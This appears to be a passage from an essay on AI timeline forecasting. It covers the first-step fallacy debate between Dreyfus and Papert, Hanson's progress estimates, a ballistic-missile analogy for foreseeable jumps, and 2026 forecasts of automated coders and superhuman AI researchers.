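Sarma and colleagues separate three things people mean when they ask when AGI will arrive: what AI systems can do, whether organisations use them, and whether society changes as a result. The forecast dates for these can be decades apart. The survey that gave 2047 for machines better than people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to install and pay for the machines.

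Most current methods forecast capability. Models based on compute, benchmark trends and time horizons all concern what an AI system can do in a test, and a hospital administrator could not use any of them to predict when nurses will be using it. Even a capability forecast that is exactly right can therefore mislead someone planning for changes in employment.

The April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish new methods from the products built with them, and both from adoption. They think the later stages will take decades, and that adoption can go no faster than people change their habits, rules and equipment. Electric motors, for example, supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and only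 about half by 1920. Owners gained little from them until they had rearranged the whole factory.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted instead that superhuman AI would have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. But in a joint statement that November, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the scenario's authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do. They also agreed that AI of that strength would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree mainly about whether companies are likely to do so.

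Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and banks, but a weaker one at AI companies. An AI company can give its researchers a new model before anyone else has it, without needing a regulator's approval or retraining a workforce that distrusts the technology. Models could therefore improve abruptly inside a few companies while most workplaces change slowly. Similarly, transatlantic speed jumped in 1919, but passengers had no regular aeroplane service until 1939.

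### The first step fallacy

Early AI researchers often saw one success as a first step toward human intelligence. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites an account in which John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. It also cites a history in which young researchers of the time believed that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human thought.

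In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that whenever researchers got a computer to do something new, they assumed that only technical work remained. He called this the fallacy of the successful first step. He thought that getting a computer to do a little of a task was a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing the task well.

Bar-Hillel's objection was about distance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned it into one about direction. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky, but they will never reach it by climbing. The argument goes like this:

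1. A program does a simple version of some intelligent task.
2. This is progress towards human intelligence only if more steps of the same sort would eventually get there.
3. They would not get there if human intelligence requires something different in kind, which such programs lack altogether.
4. The early success would have happened whether or not this is so.
5. The early success is therefore no evidence of progress towards human intelligence.

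In Adler's terms, the optimists assumed that the remaining difference was at most superficial, and Dreyfus replied that it might be radical.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a success can be more likely if one view is true than if the other is. Suppose someone thinks the path ahead is equally likely to be clear or to contain a barrier. Every step succeeds on a clear path, but if there is a barrier, each step has a 20 per cent chance of hitting it. One success then raises the chance that the path is clear from 50 to only 56 per cent, so Dreyfus was nearly right about first steps. Ten successes in a row raise it to 90 per cent. Those successes must come on harder and more varied tasks, because solving ten similar puzzles counts as only one step.

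Dreyfus also argued that there was a barrier. People notice what matters in a situation without checking everything that might, but he thought a digital computer could only apply explicit rules to separate facts. One of his examples was STUDENT, a 1964 program that solved school algebra problems written in English. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said that the program understood English, but it worked by cutting each sentence at words such as "times" and "equals" and trying to turn the pieces into equations. It would therefore read "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication.

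### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus's first papers on the subject. He complained that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a given computer could play. According to Papert, Dreyfus's theory of computing had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Papert also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

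Dreyfus had classed checkers as an activity that computers could handle and chess as one that would give them serious trouble. Papert thought the difference was one of quantity. A player has about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and about 30 in chess, so looking *n* moves ahead means examining about 7^*n* sequences in checkers and 30^*n* in chess. Looking 20 moves ahead in checkers means examining about 80 quadrillion sequences. The same amount of work would let a program look about 11 moves ahead in chess. Chess is much harder, but more computing power can overcome the difference.

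Papert then asked where the barrier was. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and that computers were near the limit of what they could do. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program beat Dreyfus soundly. If Dreyfus dismissed the program because it was not world champion, the limit he had called near was beyond the ability of most people, but if he accepted that it could play, his evidence for where the limit lay was unreliable.

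This was a strong reply to the claim about a nearby barrier, but it did not address the modest argument about first steps. Papert acknowledged that limits might exist but objected that researchers could not use this idea unless someone said where the limits were.

### What AI's later progress says about the argument

Papert was right about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching far more positions than earlier programs could. But it could only play chess, so for people who had expected chess to lead to the core of human thought, it was the sort of first step that Dreyfus had warned about.

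The outcome was different for language. Dreyfus had good reason to doubt that computers would come to handle ordinary English by being given more and more written rules and facts, and the systems that eventually succeeded learned from text instead. But he was wrong that digital computers could not do it, since language models run on them.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, simple neural networks from the 1950s, were among the early forerunners of those models. Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for perceptrons a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy, although he admitted that a complex enough network might learn. He had evidence for his pessimism, because they did well on easy problems but quickly got worse on harder ones. Perceptrons were still a first step in the right direction, but nobody could have told that from their results, which looked much like those of methods that led nowhere.

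Larger computers made part of the difference, as Papert had suggested they might, but researchers also had to learn how to train networks with many layers. In Papert's terms, "What could a million times the capacity do?" was a good question, but in 1968 nobody had the training methods needed to answer it.

The optimists' dates were no more accurate than Dreyfus's barrier. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. He was right about what computers could do but wrong about when. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, and that the Lean community certified in November 2026, certainly fulfills the second prediction, but it came almost sixty years after Simon's deadline.

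### Hanson's estimate

The opposite error is to assume that slow progress will stay slow. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, went back to an AI conference and tried to judge how far the field had come. His *AI Progress Estimate* put the previous twenty years' progress at 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed.

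At a constant speed, the remaining 90 to 95 per cent would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson said it would take at least a century and perhaps many centuries. The most impressive thing at the conference was a program that described short videos in a sentence. Human judges considered about 27 per cent of its sentences true.

Over the next five years Hanson put the same question to specialists in other areas. Melanie Mitchell gave 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1 per cent for robots that grasp things. Claire Cardie gave 20 per cent for processing human language, one of the highest figures. Even at that rate, human-level ability would have been about eighty years away, but language models were conversing as plausibly as people well within fifteen years.

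The calculation fails if progress compounds. Suppose a quantity doubles every four years. In twenty years it goes from 1 to 32, a gain of 31. If that gain is 5 per cent of the distance from the start to the goal, the goal is at about 621, and the quantity will get there in only another 17 years. At a constant rate, the remaining 95 per cent would take 380 years.

Hanson had asked the specialists about acceleration for this reason, and in 2012 they saw none. By 2016 one of them, Henry Kautz, still put the distance covered in language at only 10 per cent, but he also reported a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years, which was the more useful part of his answer.

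Hanson also asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, which prevents them from picking whichever areas did well. But it also directs the question to experts in established areas, who may be the last to notice that a method from elsewhere is about to replace their own. The neural network AlexNet won its image-recognition contest a few weeks after Hanson wrote.

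### A jump that existing trends implied

Some jumps are much easier to foresee. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, which flew at about 11,000 miles an hour. Grace estimates that such missiles cut the shortest time to get a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. In AI Impacts' survey, this jump was equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

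A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that carries it furthest, has a range of

*R* = *v*²/*g*

where *v* is its launch speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2, which is the same as √(*gR*/2). For the 1,600 miles of the shortest Atlantic crossing, this comes to about 7,000 knots.

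A bomber that took 14 hours to fly from Moscow to New York averaged about 300 knots. The first ballistic missile to cross the ocean was therefore bound to break the record by a factor of more than twenty unless aircraft caught up first, and they were not catching up, because rockets were improving faster. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, which by the same formula gives a speed of about 2,400 knots. Rockets were already much faster than any aeroplane and, like the aeroplanes of 1910, lacked only the range to cross the ocean.

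Someone who followed rockets in the early 1950s could have known roughly how big the jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would be, and could have estimated its date from the growth in rockets' range. Earlier crossing records would not have helped them predict it. A forecast like this requires a steadily improving component, a threshold it must pass, and a known link between the component and the metric that will jump.

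AI forecasters can usually measure the growth of compute or time horizons fairly well, but they rarely know the threshold at which a new ability will appear. This is why Steinhardt expected more surprises as models grew.

### Guessing the threshold for automated programming

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much an unknown threshold matters. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. For some time the group estimated when this milestone would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon.

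In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo changed two of the inputs. One was the horizon an automated coder would need at 80 per cent reliability, which came down from three years of human work to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. The other was the current doubling time, which went from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about one hour at that reliability in February. If the horizon kept doubling at a constant rate from there, it would reach the threshold on these dates:

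| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years (about 6,000 working hours) | Late 2031 | Spring 2030 |
| One year (about 2,000 working hours) | Early 2031 | Autumn 2029 |

Together the two changes make the date about two years earlier, and one of them is a judgement about what the threshold is. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than the table suggests because the group's model allows the doublings to speed up.

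By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much the doublings would speed up. The group preferred to extend the trend in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a regular rate, taking uplift from 1.5 to 2, 3 and then 5. Uplift is more closely related than horizon to what they were forecasting, but companies measure it mainly by asking their staff.

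### The projections of November 2026

Within days, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before led to much more dramatic forecasts. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

A self-reinforcing loop can reach enormous values in a short time. Suppose the next ordinary year's worth of progress takes six months, the one after it three months, the next six weeks, and so on. An unlimited number of years' progress then fits into one year. This curve is a hyperbola, like the one that fitted the growth of British warships until the 1850s and implied ships of unlimited size by 1869. Such a projection assumes that nothing limits growth, but something did limit the growth of warships.

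Cotra also says the loop might slow down because good ideas get harder to find. AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old rate. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but its help then stopped growing, progress would gradually fall back towards its earlier pace.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without any AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

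They reached these dates by several routes:

| What the forecasters extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Models' skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed-up gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
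| Davidson's simple model of the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on the same few months of information about one company. An error in that information would shift several of the results in the same direction. The slowest forecast relies on staff's reports of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues suspect may be too optimistic. Davidson's model gives its date only if better software alone can sustain the loop.

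The main input is the acceleration due to AI, which they put at 1.7 times the old rate. This is about the figure that results from crediting AI with 80 per cent of the increase in METR's overall estimate of 1.9. By the same arithmetic, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall figure gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.6. If the contribution were near 1.2, much of the case for 2027 would disappear. Outsiders cannot narrow the range, because METR's reasons for the 80 per cent are in the part of its report that Anthropic removed.

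The forecasters' model is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of an AI contribution of 1.7 or more by November at under 4 per cent. Either something unlikely happened, the new estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They got their February date by running the same model and discarding every run that did not match the new estimate. That is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but the date depends on a small set of runs from a model that had just done badly.

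Adding the condition that AI's contribution had been only 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later. This makes sense, since the loop depends on how fast the contribution is growing as well as how large it is. A revised figure for one month can therefore change the forecast.

The straight-line forecast is less exposed to these problems because it does not depend on progress speeding up any further. If the recent rate continues, the forecast date is still 2027. But the forecast does assume that skill at choosing research directions can rise steadily to the required level, and that a company would then have everything it needs to do without human researchers. The weaknesses that Epoch's staff found in the same month, such as settling for a first idea, may be the last to disappear, or they may be gone in the next model.

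A repeat of METR's study in mid-2027 would test these forecasts. If AI's contribution is compounding, progress should by then be well above twice the old rate. A rate still near twice the old one would fit the straight-line forecast but count heavily against Cotra's extrapolation. A return towards the old pace would suggest that the acceleration of 2026 was a jump, with a smaller lasting change in slope than METR's figure implied.
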